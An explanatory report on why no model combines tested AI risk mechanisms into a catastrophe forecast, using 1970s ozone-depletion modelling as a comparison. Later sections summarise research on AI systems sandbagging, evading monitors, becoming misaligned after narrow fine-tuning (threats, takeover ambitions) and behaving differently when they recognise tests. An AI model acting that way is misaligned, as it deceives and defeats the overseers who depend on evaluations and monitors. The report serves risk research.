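# Why no model combines tested AI risk mechanisms into a prediction of catastrophe

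## How ozone models turned laboratory measurements into a forecast

Research on AI risk studies how AI systems could cause serious harm through misuse, through accidents, or by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Some of this research is experimental. For example, researchers can train a language model to write software, reward it each time its code passes an automatic test, and count how often it learns to tamper with the test while leaving the code broken. A cause-and-effect process like this, which researchers can test on its own, is a component mechanism. Many in the field worry most about a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity or leaves people permanently unable to correct or stop AI systems. Nobody has a model that takes the measured strengths of several component mechanisms, simulates how they interact over the years, and returns a probability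 of catastrophe. This report examines why no such model exists and how much the available substitutes can do in its place.

An integrating model combines separately measured mechanisms, simulates how they interact over time, and calculates a quantity for the whole system. Atmospheric scientists built such models in the 1970s to find out how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in aerosol cans and refrigerators, would affect the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Nobody could run the experiment on the atmosphere itself, which Wofsy and Logan (1982), in *Recent Developments in Stratospheric Photochemistry*, gave as one reason their field had to rely on simulation. They admitted that the models were too simple for the real atmosphere and yet often too complicated to understand. The models produced numerical forecasts of an ozone loss that nobody had yet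 observed and that lay decades ahead, and the scientists left a good record of how those forecasts changed and where they went wrong.

### Chlorine and its partners

CFCs barely dissolve in water and react with nothing in the lower atmosphere. They survive, as Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, explains, until the slow circulation of the air lifts them into the stratosphere, the layer that reaches from about 12 to 15 km up to about 50 km. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

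Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine acts as a catalyst because the second reaction releases the chlorine atom that the first one used. The same atom can then repeat the cycle, so a few parts per billion of chlorine can affect a much larger amount of ozone. Each cycle converts one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen. Sunlight keeps splitting ozone into O₂ and a free oxygen atom, and nearly all of these atoms form ozone again within seconds. Chemists therefore count ozone and free oxygen atoms together and treat the loss of either as a loss of ozone.

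The speed of the cycle depends on rate constants, which chemists measure in the laboratory and which usually change with temperature. The rate of the second reaction is *k* × [ClO] × [O], where *k* is the rate constant and the square brackets stand for concentrations. Ozone models needed dozens of these constants because other gases also react with chlorine and its compounds. Methane reacts with free chlorine to form hydrochloric acid (HCl), which does not destroy ozone. Nitrogen dioxide combines with ClO to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which is also harmless to ozone. The hydroxyl radical (OH), a short-lived fragment of water, reacts with HCl and frees the chlorine again.

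Through reactions like these, the output of one mechanism changes the strength of another, which is called coupling. Owens and Fisher, at the chemical company DuPont, calculated how 18 parts per billion by volume (ppbv) of stratospheric chlorine would change the ozone column, the total ozone above a point on the ground. The column shrank by 4.5% with 31 ppbv of reactive nitrogen present and by 45% with 13 ppbv, so a chemist who knew the chlorine reactions perfectly but had the nitrogen wrong could have been wrong about the ozone loss by a factor of ten. Their result appears in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) international ozone assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*.

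### The equation

Most of the early forecasts came from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air, averaged over the globe, and follow each gas up and down it. Pyle, Butler and colleagues, in *Assessment Models*, the preceding chapter of the same assessment, give the equation that every such model solves. With the transport term written as a flux, it reads

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = P - Lc - \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial z} + S, \qquad \phi = -K_z\,\rho\,\frac{\partial (c/\rho)}{\partial z}$$

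Here *c* is the concentration of one gas at altitude *z*, *t* is time and ρ is the density of the air. The rate of change of the concentration equals production minus loss, minus the divergence of the vertical flux (how much more gas leaves a layer of air than enters it), plus any other source or sink *S*.

Laboratory measurements enter the model through the production term *P* and the loss term *Lc*. Calculating these terms requires the rate constant of every reaction that makes or destroys the gas, how strongly each molecule absorbs each wavelength of light, and how bright the sun is at those wavelengths at each altitude. For ozone, chlorine's share of the loss is 2*k*[ClO][O], with the factor of 2 because each cycle removes both an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom.

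The flux cannot come from laboratory measurements. The model treats all atmospheric winds and waves as diffusion, and the coefficient *K<sub>z</sub>* sets how quickly gas spreads upwards or downwards. Modellers chose values of *K<sub>z</sub>* that reproduced the observed distribution of tracers, such as methane, nitrous oxide and radioactive debris from nuclear tests. Pyle and colleagues call the treatment purely empirical. The values in use differed by up to a factor of ten at some altitudes, and it seemed possible that no single set would fit both nitrous oxide and methane.

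Finally, the modeller specifies the conditions at the bottom of the column, which the model does not compute. These outside conditions are how much CFC people release each year and how much methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide the air contains.

The computer then solves one equation for each gas at each altitude and moves forward in small time steps. The ClO concentration from one equation enters the loss term of the ozone equation. The new ozone amount changes how much ultraviolet light reaches the air below, and that light changes how fast CFCs break up. The model adds up the ozone over all altitudes to get the ozone column, and the forecast is the change in that column.

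A much cruder version shows the logic by hand. Put the whole atmosphere in one box, let people release a gas at a constant rate *E*, and let the average molecule survive for a lifetime *T*. The amount in the box, its burden *B*, obeys

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = E - \frac{B}{T}$$

If emissions stay constant, the burden levels off at *E* × *T*, where the loss *B*/*T* equals the emission. For CFC-12, one of the two main CFCs, Johnston and colleagues put the 1980 release at 433 gigagrams a year (a gigagram is a thousand tonnes), and five one-dimensional models gave lifetimes between 126 and 154 years. The burden would therefore level off between 55,000 and 67,000 gigagrams. The air of 1980 contained 285 parts per trillion of CFC-12, or roughly 6,000 gigagrams, so even constant emissions would raise the burden about tenfold. With a lifetime of 140 years, only a little over half of that rise would happen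 in the first century, and the 1985 chapter warns that CFCs will not come near a steady state within the next hundred years.

The box model replaces all of the full model's chemistry and transport with one number, *T*. Five groups using the same rate constants still got values of *T* that differed by more than a fifth, because they modeled air movement differently and made different assumptions about how sunlight breaks up the molecules.

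### Six groups with the same inputs

By 1985 the published forecasts rested on so many different assumptions that they were hard to compare, so Johnston, Kaufman and their panel set standard scenarios and invited modellers to run them. Each scenario was a set of assumptions about how outside conditions would change over time. The panel chose typical scenarios, which were "not necessarily most likely". All the groups used the same figures for sunlight and the rate constants that a NASA panel had recommended that year, but each kept its own treatment of air movement, boundary values and numerical methods. Six groups ran one-dimensional models: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Harvard, the firm Atmospheric and Environmental Research, DuPont, the Belgian Institute for Aeronomy and the Max Planck Institute in Mainz.

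With CFC release held at the 1980 rate until the atmosphere settled, total ozone fell by about 5 to 7% in models with fixed temperatures and by about 6 to 9% in models with temperature feedback, which let the air warm or cool as its composition changes. The results agreed fairly well for a quantity nobody had measured, but the groups shared their chemistry, so the spread reflects little more than the choices left open to them. When the panel raised the chlorine to 15 ppbv, the range widened to between 9 and 22%, partly because the models started with different amounts of nitrogen.

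The results changed far more when other gases changed too. The Livermore group, with temperature feedback, obtained these changes in total ozone relative to an atmosphere without CFCs:

| Assumed atmosphere | 8 ppbv chlorine | 15 ppbv chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine alone | −5.7% | −12.4% |
| Plus doubled methane and 20% more nitrous oxide | −2.8% | −7.2% |
| Plus doubled carbon dioxide as well | +0.2% | −4.6% |

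Methane converts chlorine to HCl and helps produce ozone at lower altitudes. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. With 8 ppbv of chlorine, these effects together cancelled the whole loss in the Livermore model, while the three other groups that ran the same combination got ozone changes of 0.0, −1.4 and −5.2%. Researchers could not use one-dimensional models to predict even whether ozone would rise or fall without knowing future levels of methane and carbon dioxide.

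Adding up the separate effects would not have given the combined figures. When each gas was changed alone in the same model, doubled methane raised total ozone by 2.9%, the extra nitrous oxide lowered it by 1.7%, and doubled carbon dioxide raised it by 3.5%. Adding these to the −12.4% for 15 ppbv of chlorine gives −7.7%, but the model gave −4.6% when all the changes acted together. The comparison is rough because the single-gas runs started from the air of 1980 and the chlorine runs from air without CFCs, but Johnston and colleagues also conclude that the individual effects do not add. They liken the single-gas runs to partial derivatives, which describe the effect of changing one variable while the others are held constant.

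Global averages also hid differences between latitudes. Two-dimensional models, which also resolve latitude, gave a global ozone loss of about 9% for constant emissions, with losses of about 4% in the tropics, 9% in temperate zones and 14% near the poles.

All of these figures depend on the scenario assumed. In runs where CFC emissions grew by 3% a year and the other gases rose too, the ozone column had shrunk by 10% after 70 years and was still falling fast. With CFC growth of 0 or 1.5% a year, the change stayed fairly small. The modellers could not work out which growth rate to expect from laboratory reaction rates. The panel thought that, as the models improved, the trends in methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide would probably become the biggest source of error.

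### Drawing the rate constants at random

The NASA panel attached an uncertainty to every rate constant it recommended. For the reaction of ClO with atomic oxygen, the true value could plausibly be higher or lower than the recommended one by a factor of 1.43. Modellers used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how dozens of these uncertainties together affected the forecast. They ran the model many times, each time drawing every rate constant at random from its range, and looked at the spread of the results.

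The Livermore group ran a hundred pairs of simulations. In each pair, one simulation was of an atmosphere without CFCs and the other was of an atmosphere with 15 ppbv of chlorine, doubled methane and 20% more nitrous oxide. The group discarded two pairs that gave extreme ozone losses and far less nitrogen than anyone had measured. The ozone loss was 7.7% with the recommended constants, and the one-standard-deviation range was 1.9 to 13.5%.

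Stolarski and Douglass used a model from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to run 329 cases for CFC release at the 1985 rate. The recommended constants gave an ozone loss of 5.0%. The average over the random draws was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. (The chapter's closing summary prints slightly smaller figures for these runs.) The most common result was a loss of 2 to 3%, but a long tail of much larger losses, which the run with the recommended constants could not show, pulled the average up.

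Stolarski and Douglass then narrowed the spread by discarding the many random combinations that produced a present-day atmosphere unlike the real one. They kept only the cases in which nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide and ClO at 25 km fell within the range of measurements. That left 125 cases for emissions at the 1980 rate, with an average loss of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The panel wanted this screening to become the standard tool. It constrained predictions based on laboratory numbers with measurements of the actual atmosphere, which was possible because people could measure those gases there.

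Another Livermore exercise varied nine reactions one at a time. The reaction that turns nitrous oxide into nitric oxide contributed most to the uncertainty, ahead of the chlorine reaction ClO + O, so the forecast of chlorine's effect depended considerably on nitrogen chemistry.

### How the official estimate moved

In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC release would eventually cause an ozone loss of about 7%. Its estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, with half of the loss due within 30 years, then fell to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), a news report in *Physics Today*, covers the 1979 increase, gives the 1976 figure as 7.5%, and notes that a British government report of the time described such estimates as being of doubtful significance. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in October 1978, before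 the last three Academy estimates, according to the online chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

These swings came mainly from changes outside chlorine chemistry. Below 25 km, the models of 1979 calculated more than ten times as much ClO as balloon instruments measured, and only a fifth to a half as much nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide. McConnell and Evans had pointed out in 1978 that a single error, too much OH, would explain all of this. Wofsy and Logan describe how laboratory groups then re-measured the reaction of OH with nitric acid and found that it speeds up in the cold, while others revised the rates for a related compound, peroxynitric acid. Both reactions remove OH, so the new values lowered the calculated OH at 20 km about threefold. ClO at that height varies as the square of OH, so it dropped nearly tenfold, and the model came into fair agreement with the measurements.

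Neither of the reactions that did this involves chlorine. Both are slow, and slow reactions are hard to study at stratospheric temperatures and pressures; Wofsy and Logan expected "further chemical surprises" from them. The Livermore group repeated one standard CFC calculation almost every year with the latest constants. It calculated an ozone loss of 14% in 1975, 7% in 1977, 19% in 1979, 5% in 1981, 4% in 1984 and 7% in 1985. Each figure was the best available at the time. The 1985 panel said nobody should be unduly surprised if its own 7% became 4% or 12% by 1988.

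The actual ozone loss fell outside all of these ranges. In 1985 Farman and colleagues reported that the ozone column over Antarctica had been 5 to 30% smaller, depending on the season, in 1980–84 than in 1957–73. A two-dimensional model from Mainz had the loss there at 2 to 3%. By the time Solomon wrote her review, about half of the column was disappearing every September. The cause was a set of reactions that every version of the forecast had left out. HCl and chlorine nitrate hold chlorine in forms that do not destroy ozone, but they react with each other and release it on the surfaces of cloud particles, which form in the extreme cold of the polar stratosphere. Johnston and colleagues had already listed this reaction among several that are very slow in the gas but fast on the walls of laboratory vessels, and they thought it might occur on droplets of sulphuric acid. They left it out because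 nobody had measured its rate on any material found in the stratosphere.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in the model, such as the rate constant for OH and nitric acid. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model contains the right mechanisms and connections, and the missing cloud reactions are an example. Monte Carlo simulation as these groups used it deals only with parameter uncertainty. It varies the rate constants of reactions already in the equations, so more runs would not have produced the Antarctic hole. Comparing models reveals some structural uncertainty, since groups that treat transport differently will get different answers, but it can't reveal an omission they all share. In 1985 all six groups had made the same omission, even though their models agreed well on a large loss near 40 km, a prediction that later allowed a real test.

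The 1985 panel estimated that doubts about air movement added uncertainty of a factor of two, a figure it said was based on expert judgment rather than statistics. Together with uncertainty in the rate constants, this made the total uncertainty for a given scenario perhaps a factor of four. The panel wrote that the effect of unknown chemical species and reactions "cannot be quantified".

In *Theoretical Predictions*, a chapter of the 1989 ozone assessment, Brasseur, Boville and colleagues projected future ozone using only gas-phase reactions. They knew that reactions on cloud particles were important over the poles, but left them out because the rates on particle surfaces were too uncertain to use.

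## What a comparable model of AI catastrophe would need

A model of AI catastrophe would need a counterpart to each of the seven kinds of part in the ozone models: an outcome with a time window, state variables (quantities that describe the system at a given moment, as gas concentrations describe the air), a rule for how each variable changes, couplings between the variables, outside conditions, a stated uncertainty, and intermediate quantities that people can observe before the outcome. Researchers have supplied fragments of most of these. Some parts lack only reliable numbers, but for others nobody has settled what to measure, which is the harder problem.

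### The outcome

The ozone groups all forecast the same quantity, the ozone column, which ground instruments had been measuring since at least the 1950s. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, describes the equivalent output for AI as the probability that a system exceeds a specific harm threshold within a defined time.

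Two risk models could include the same mechanisms and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe if they define it by different thresholds. Jackson and colleagues report that California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, ties catastrophic risk to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people. A threshold of a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, 16 million times the law's figure of 50.

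Loss of control is even harder to define. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control comes in levels, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. For example, a company might be unable to correct its AI systems while the government could still cut the power to its data centre. Chin and colleagues add that partial losses of control have existed for a long time. A model that counted all of them would therefore give a probability close to one, much higher than a model that counted only a permanent loss by humanity as a whole.

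Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They write the probability of reaching at least one of them as

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

Here *E* is any of the three outcomes, *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once such a catastrophe has happened. The equation's last term covers cases without a sudden disaster, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. The equation follows from the rules of probability and contains no numbers, but it shows that a model of sudden disasters alone would leave out part of the risk. It also shows a measurement problem that the ozone modellers never had,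 because nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, only that people have not recovered by a certain date.

### State variables and their laws of change

An ozone model tracked each gas in units that any laboratory could reproduce. An AI model would have to track at least the capability of AI systems, the number of AI agents in use and their permissions, the prevalence of misaligned behaviour, the ability of people to detect it, and society's ability to recover from damage. (An agent is a system in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

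There are many measurements of AI capability, mostly scores on standard sets of tasks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that researchers often treat these scores as the output of a risk model when they are inputs to it. A model that is good at finding software flaws does no harm until someone uses it against a target, and the harm depends on the attacker and the target's defenses. For the same reason, Jackson and colleagues want to model whole systems, including their tools and interfaces. A language model that can delete a company's files poses a different risk than the same model with permission only to read them.

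*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the prevalence and detection of misaligned behaviour. It scores 13 models on 29 tasks covering behaviour such as power-seeking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The tasks are grouped under misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, and the scores for these three factors are multiplied into one loss-of-control score.

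The score was tested as a predictor of failures in 20 contained scenarios, each with 20 cases, in which a model pursues a harmful goal and tries to escape notice. GPT-4.1 read the record of each case and looked for misbehaviour. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful goal and GPT-4.1 missed the misbehaviour. Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. When failure rates were compared scenario by scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

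Few other studies have combined component tests and then checked the combination against something else, as Huang and colleagues did. But they built each scenario from one aspect of each factor, so the score and the failure rates partly depend on the same things, and some agreement between them is unsurprising. The score also has no unit of time and ignores how many copies of a model are running, so twice the score does not mean twice as many catastrophes a year.

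The numerical evidence is weakest for recovery. In a readiness assessment dated 31 August 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rates the world's capacity for incident response and system recovery at around 40% and its capacity for reporting incidents at about a quarter. The 40% rating is not a probability of recovery, and no study has shown how to convert it into one.

Each variable would also need an equation for how it changes over time. In the ozone equation, this was production minus loss, plus whatever the air carried in. For misaligned behaviour, production would be the rate at which training introduces it, and loss the rate at which developers find it and train it out. Huang and colleagues' scores describe existing models at one point in time and include neither rate. For capability, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a loop in which better AI makes AI research more productive,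 which leads to better AI. They point out that the loop's existence does not establish how fast capability will grow, because computing power, energy, data and diminishing returns could all limit it. *dynamical models of ai governability*, a working set of coupled equations from the research group EleutherAI, predicts the uncooperative share of AI labour but takes the growth of that labour as given.

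### Couplings and outside conditions

For AI, couplings like the one between chlorine and nitrogen are mostly conjecture. Huang and colleagues did find one, however, by comparing variants of Alibaba's Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning variants were more capable and showed stronger misaligned motives, so a modeller who raised capability but left motives unchanged would be ignoring this evidence.

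Researchers disagree about how to combine the variables. Huang and colleagues multiply them because they think loss of control needs motive, capability and weak oversight together. Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying everything because a single zero then makes the result zero, even though an AI system with no direct access to tools, for example, can still cause harm through a person who acts on its advice. Their own formula for catastrophe combines four pathways (autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition) using a function, Φ, which they leave undefined as a placeholder for relationships that nobody has measured.

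A model would also need to represent outside conditions such as war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that wars in which the great powers do not fight each other directly make misaligned systems more likely to be in use and more likely to hold risky permissions, and make detection harder. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for these links is weaker than for its claims about escalation and terrorism. If the links hold, one outside condition would change several of the model's state variables at once.

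Ozone modellers could also treat CFC emissions as a fixed input, because the chemistry of the stratosphere had no effect on how many aerosol cans people bought. But AI systems already help to write the software that trains their successors, and governments may tighten regulation after an accident. A model that treats the pace of AI research and regulation as fixed inputs therefore leaves out feedback that might determine the result.

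### Uncertainty and early checks

Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale for expressing uncertainty devised by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At level 0, an analyst only names the hazard. Level 3 gives a single best estimate, level 4 a full probability distribution of losses, and level 5 a family of such distributions that shows how far the sources disagree. The Monte Carlo runs for ozone reached roughly level 4 for a given scenario. An AI model would need a range for every input to do the same.

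Those inputs would come from experiments, records of past incidents and expert judgement, and Jackson and colleagues identify problems with each. Test scores are better evidence that a capability exists than of how often, or with what effect, people will use it. Incident records suffer from selective reporting and often leave out what the AI contributed. Experts need calibration data before they can give informed estimates.

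Ozone modellers could also check their models against measurements of gases such as ClO long before the dates they were forecasting. Sienicki and Sienicki propose three probabilities that could provide similar checks for AI: timely detection given a specified dangerous behaviour, successful intervention given timely detection, and recovery given a specified disruption. Detection is timely only if an effective response is still possible. Each estimate would apply only to a stated set of tasks, permissions and period of observation, and local recoveries would not establish the probability of recovering from a worldwide disruption.

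| Ozone model | AI counterpart | Measured so far | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the ozone column by a given year | Probability of a defined catastrophe by a given year | Nothing directly | An agreed threshold, and a test for permanence |
| Concentration of each gas | Capability | Scores on standard tasks | A conversion from score to harm |
| | Number and permissions of agents | Companies' own usage records | A public count sorted by what agents may do |
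| | Prevalence of misaligned behaviour | Rates in staged tests | Rates in ordinary use |
| | Detection | Misses by one monitor in contained scenarios | Misses in live systems |
| | Ability to recover | Readiness ratings | Chance of recovery from a very large disruption |
| Rate constants and vertical mixing | Law of change for each variable | Comparisons of existing models | Rates at which training adds misaligned behaviour and developers remove it |
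| Chlorine's dependence on nitrogen | Effect of each variable on the others | A few pairs, such as reasoning and motive | Most other pairs |
| Future emissions | Computing power, competition, regulation, war | Past trends | Probabilities for the possible courses |
| Spread of Monte Carlo results | Spread of the catastrophe probability | Disagreement among experts | Ranges that rest on measurement |
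| ClO and nitrogen gases at 25 km | Rates of timely detection, intervention and recovery | Some staged tests of detection | The same rates in deployment |

### Four invented numbers

A very small model shows what these gaps do to a forecast. All its numbers are invented. Let *N* be the number of risky agent runs a year, meaning runs in which the agent has enough access to do serious harm. Let *a* be the chance that a run includes a serious attempt to do so, *u* the chance that an attempt goes undetected, and *r* the chance that an undetected attempt becomes irreversible. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then

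$$\lambda = N \times a \times u \times r$$

Formulas of this kind already exist. Touzet and colleagues quote one by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that misuse leads to harm. Multiplying this product by the number of runs per year gives a rate.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 risky runs a year and one in 10,000 includes a serious attempt, for a total of 100 attempts. If monitors miss one attempt in 100, one goes undetected each year on average. If one undetected attempt in 1,000 becomes irreversible, the expected number of catastrophes, λ, is 0.001 a year. Over ten years the expected number is 0.01, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%. The exponential converts the expected number, which can be larger than one, into a probability.

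If the number of runs instead doubles every year and nothing else changes, the yearly counts rise from 1 million to 512 million over ten years and total 1,023 million. The expected number of catastrophes is then 1,023 × 0.001 = 1.023, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−1.023), or about 64%. Half of the expected total falls in the tenth year, and the chance of no catastrophe in the first five years is 97%.

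The next table gives the ten-year probability for different growth rates and chances of an attempt, with the other two factors unchanged.

| Growth in risky runs | Attempt in 1 of 20,000 runs | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% a year | 5.5% | 10.7% | 20.3% |
| 100% a year | 40% | 64% | 87% |

Laboratory experiments bear mainly on the chance of an attempt. If that chance is one in 10,000 per run, a test of 1,000 runs would show no attempt about nine times out of ten. To forecast such rare behaviour, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each of many queries would draw out a given bad behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, and they extrapolated that growth to forecast misbehaviour at up to 1,000 times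 as many queries as they had tested. The method needs the eventual number of queries as an input, which depends on customers, prices and the supply of chips.

The tests by Huang and colleagues measure the attempt and the monitor's failure to notice it together, since a case counts only when both happen. But their scenarios supply the harmful goal, so the failure rate applies to models already in a bad situation and doesn't measure how often ordinary use would put them there. No experiment measures the chance that an undetected attempt becomes irreversible. Changing the invented figure for that chance from one in 1,000 to one in 100 would multiply the expected number of catastrophes by ten, and no laboratory result could rule out the higher figure.

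Holding *a*, *u* and *r* constant assumes that ten years of new models will be as likely to misbehave as today's, and that monitors will keep catching the same share of attempts. If the share that monitors miss halved every year while runs doubled, the two trends would cancel and the ten-year probability would return to 1%. Treating the runs as independent assumes that no attempt affects the next. Touzet and colleagues use phishing as a counterexample, because attackers learn from 100 failures before attempt 101. A model that ignores this learning underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. Multiplying average values also assumes that the factors do not rise and fall together, but a war that doubled the number of risky runs, the attempt rate and the miss rate would raise λ eightfold.

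Because λ is a product, doubling the number of runs has the same effect as doubling the chance of an attempt. Even if experiments narrowed the attempt rate to within a factor of two, the estimate would still range from 1% to 64% depending on how quickly companies deploy agents. In this example, going from no growth in runs to yearly doubling changes the estimate as much as a hundredfold error in the attempt rate would.

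### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whereas a conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if outside conditions followed a stated course. The 1% and the 64% are both conditional projections, the first for constant use and the second for use that doubles every year, so they can both be right. Most of the ozone results, such as the 1985 figures for constant CFC emissions, were also conditional projections.

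Turning projections into a forecast requires assigning a probability to each possible course of the outside conditions and taking the weighted average. With a probability of 50% for no growth, 30% for growth of 50% a year and 20% for yearly doubling, the three projections in the middle column of the table average about 17%. Swapping the weights on no growth and yearly doubling raises the average to about 35%, with the same attempt rate, monitors and chance of irreversibility.

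Published figures for AI catastrophe are often conditional as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which deals with how countries could verify an agreement to restrain AI development, takes three of its numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If development runs at full speed, the takeoff, a period of very rapid progress in AI, lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The probability falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper states that its numbers "describe a scenario" and are not estimates of catastrophe risk, and it repeats the analysis with 25% in place of 75% for the full-speed case. A forecast would need the probability that governments impose such a cap and a reason to prefer 75% to 25% if they do not.

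## Why findings from AI experiments cannot yet be combined

Even if laboratories had measured the three probabilities in the formula for λ (a serious attempt, a missed attempt and irreversible harm), multiplying them would not give a forecast. Each measurement would hold only for the models and conditions tested, and the three probabilities might rise and fall together. Developers, attackers and AI systems would also change their behaviour in response to the results. Conservation of mass limited the errors in ozone models, but AI has no equivalent constraint.

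### A rate that belongs to one model

A molecule of ClO in a laboratory flask is identical to one 25 km up in the atmosphere. If a chemist measures how fast ClO reacts with atomic oxygen, the result holds wherever the temperature and pressure match those in the flask, and it will still hold in fifty years.

A measured rate of AI misbehaviour is specific to one model, one set of prompts, one set of tools and one training run. Emergent misalignment shows how much these details matter. It occurs when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to do one narrow bad thing and it then misbehaves in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code began to include threats to harm people and ambitions to take over the world.

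Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models of very different sizes. They fine-tuned each open model separately on insecure code and on secure code, and did this twice with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. Each resulting model completed 240 sentence openings three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. When given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 described ending the friendship after training on secure code, and hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

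Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. GPT-4o met this criterion. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met it with both seeds, and three others met it with only one.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the training examples, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice. The table compares their result with those of Schreiber and Goldstein.

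| What changed | Effect on emergent misalignment |
|---|---|
| The model, with insecure code each time | Consistent in 2 of 12 open models |
| The random seed | Present with one seed and absent with the other in 3 of 12 |
| Reckless medical advice in place of insecure code | Present in all 12 |
| The same content written as code in place of advice | 52.5% less on average |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped after 8 of 40 training steps | None detectable, with at least 93% of the coding task learned |
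| GPT-4o trained at 3% of the usual learning rate | 76.5% less |
| 48 questions fixed in advance in place of 8 picked afterwards | 6% misaligned answers in place of 20% |

Even a single fine-tuned model's answers vary widely in harmlessness from question to question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found scores ranging from 73 on some questions to 99 on others.

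To estimate the rate at which training introduces misaligned behaviour, a modeller would have to know how developers will set each of these details in models that don't exist yet. The tendency of larger models to show more emergent misalignment might help, since size accounted for 45% of the variation between models. But this finding rests on 13 models and comes mostly from the few with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

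### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a reaction rate, an AI model's behaviour may depend on whether anyone is measuring it, because many models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the closed models the newest from each developer did best.

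Some models also write that they may be in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat these figures as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Suppose, for example, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves in one run out of 2,000 otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in one run out of 2,500. If later training raises recognition to 80%, they will see it in one run out of 10,000 and conclude that the model has become four times safer, although its behaviour in ordinary use has not changed. A modeller who put the rate of one in 10,000 into the formula for λ would underestimate the expected number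 of catastrophes by a factor of five.

That is an extreme case, and the evidence that models act on what they recognise is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews several studies of the question. Among them, Sheshadri and colleagues tested 25 models for a compliance gap, a difference in how readily a model complies with requests depending on whether it appears to be observed, and found a gap above 1% in only five. Knecht and colleagues, also in the review, found that written remarks about being tested had little effect on behaviour. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues list experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour shifted. The correction may be small for most current models, but researchers cannot assume it will be small for the next one.

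Developers have begun to check whether models recognize that they are being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam language model remarks on being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar, except in tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), where Beam sometimes points out that the user is attempting one. This comparison can miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't mention it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal signals of each of the six models studied.

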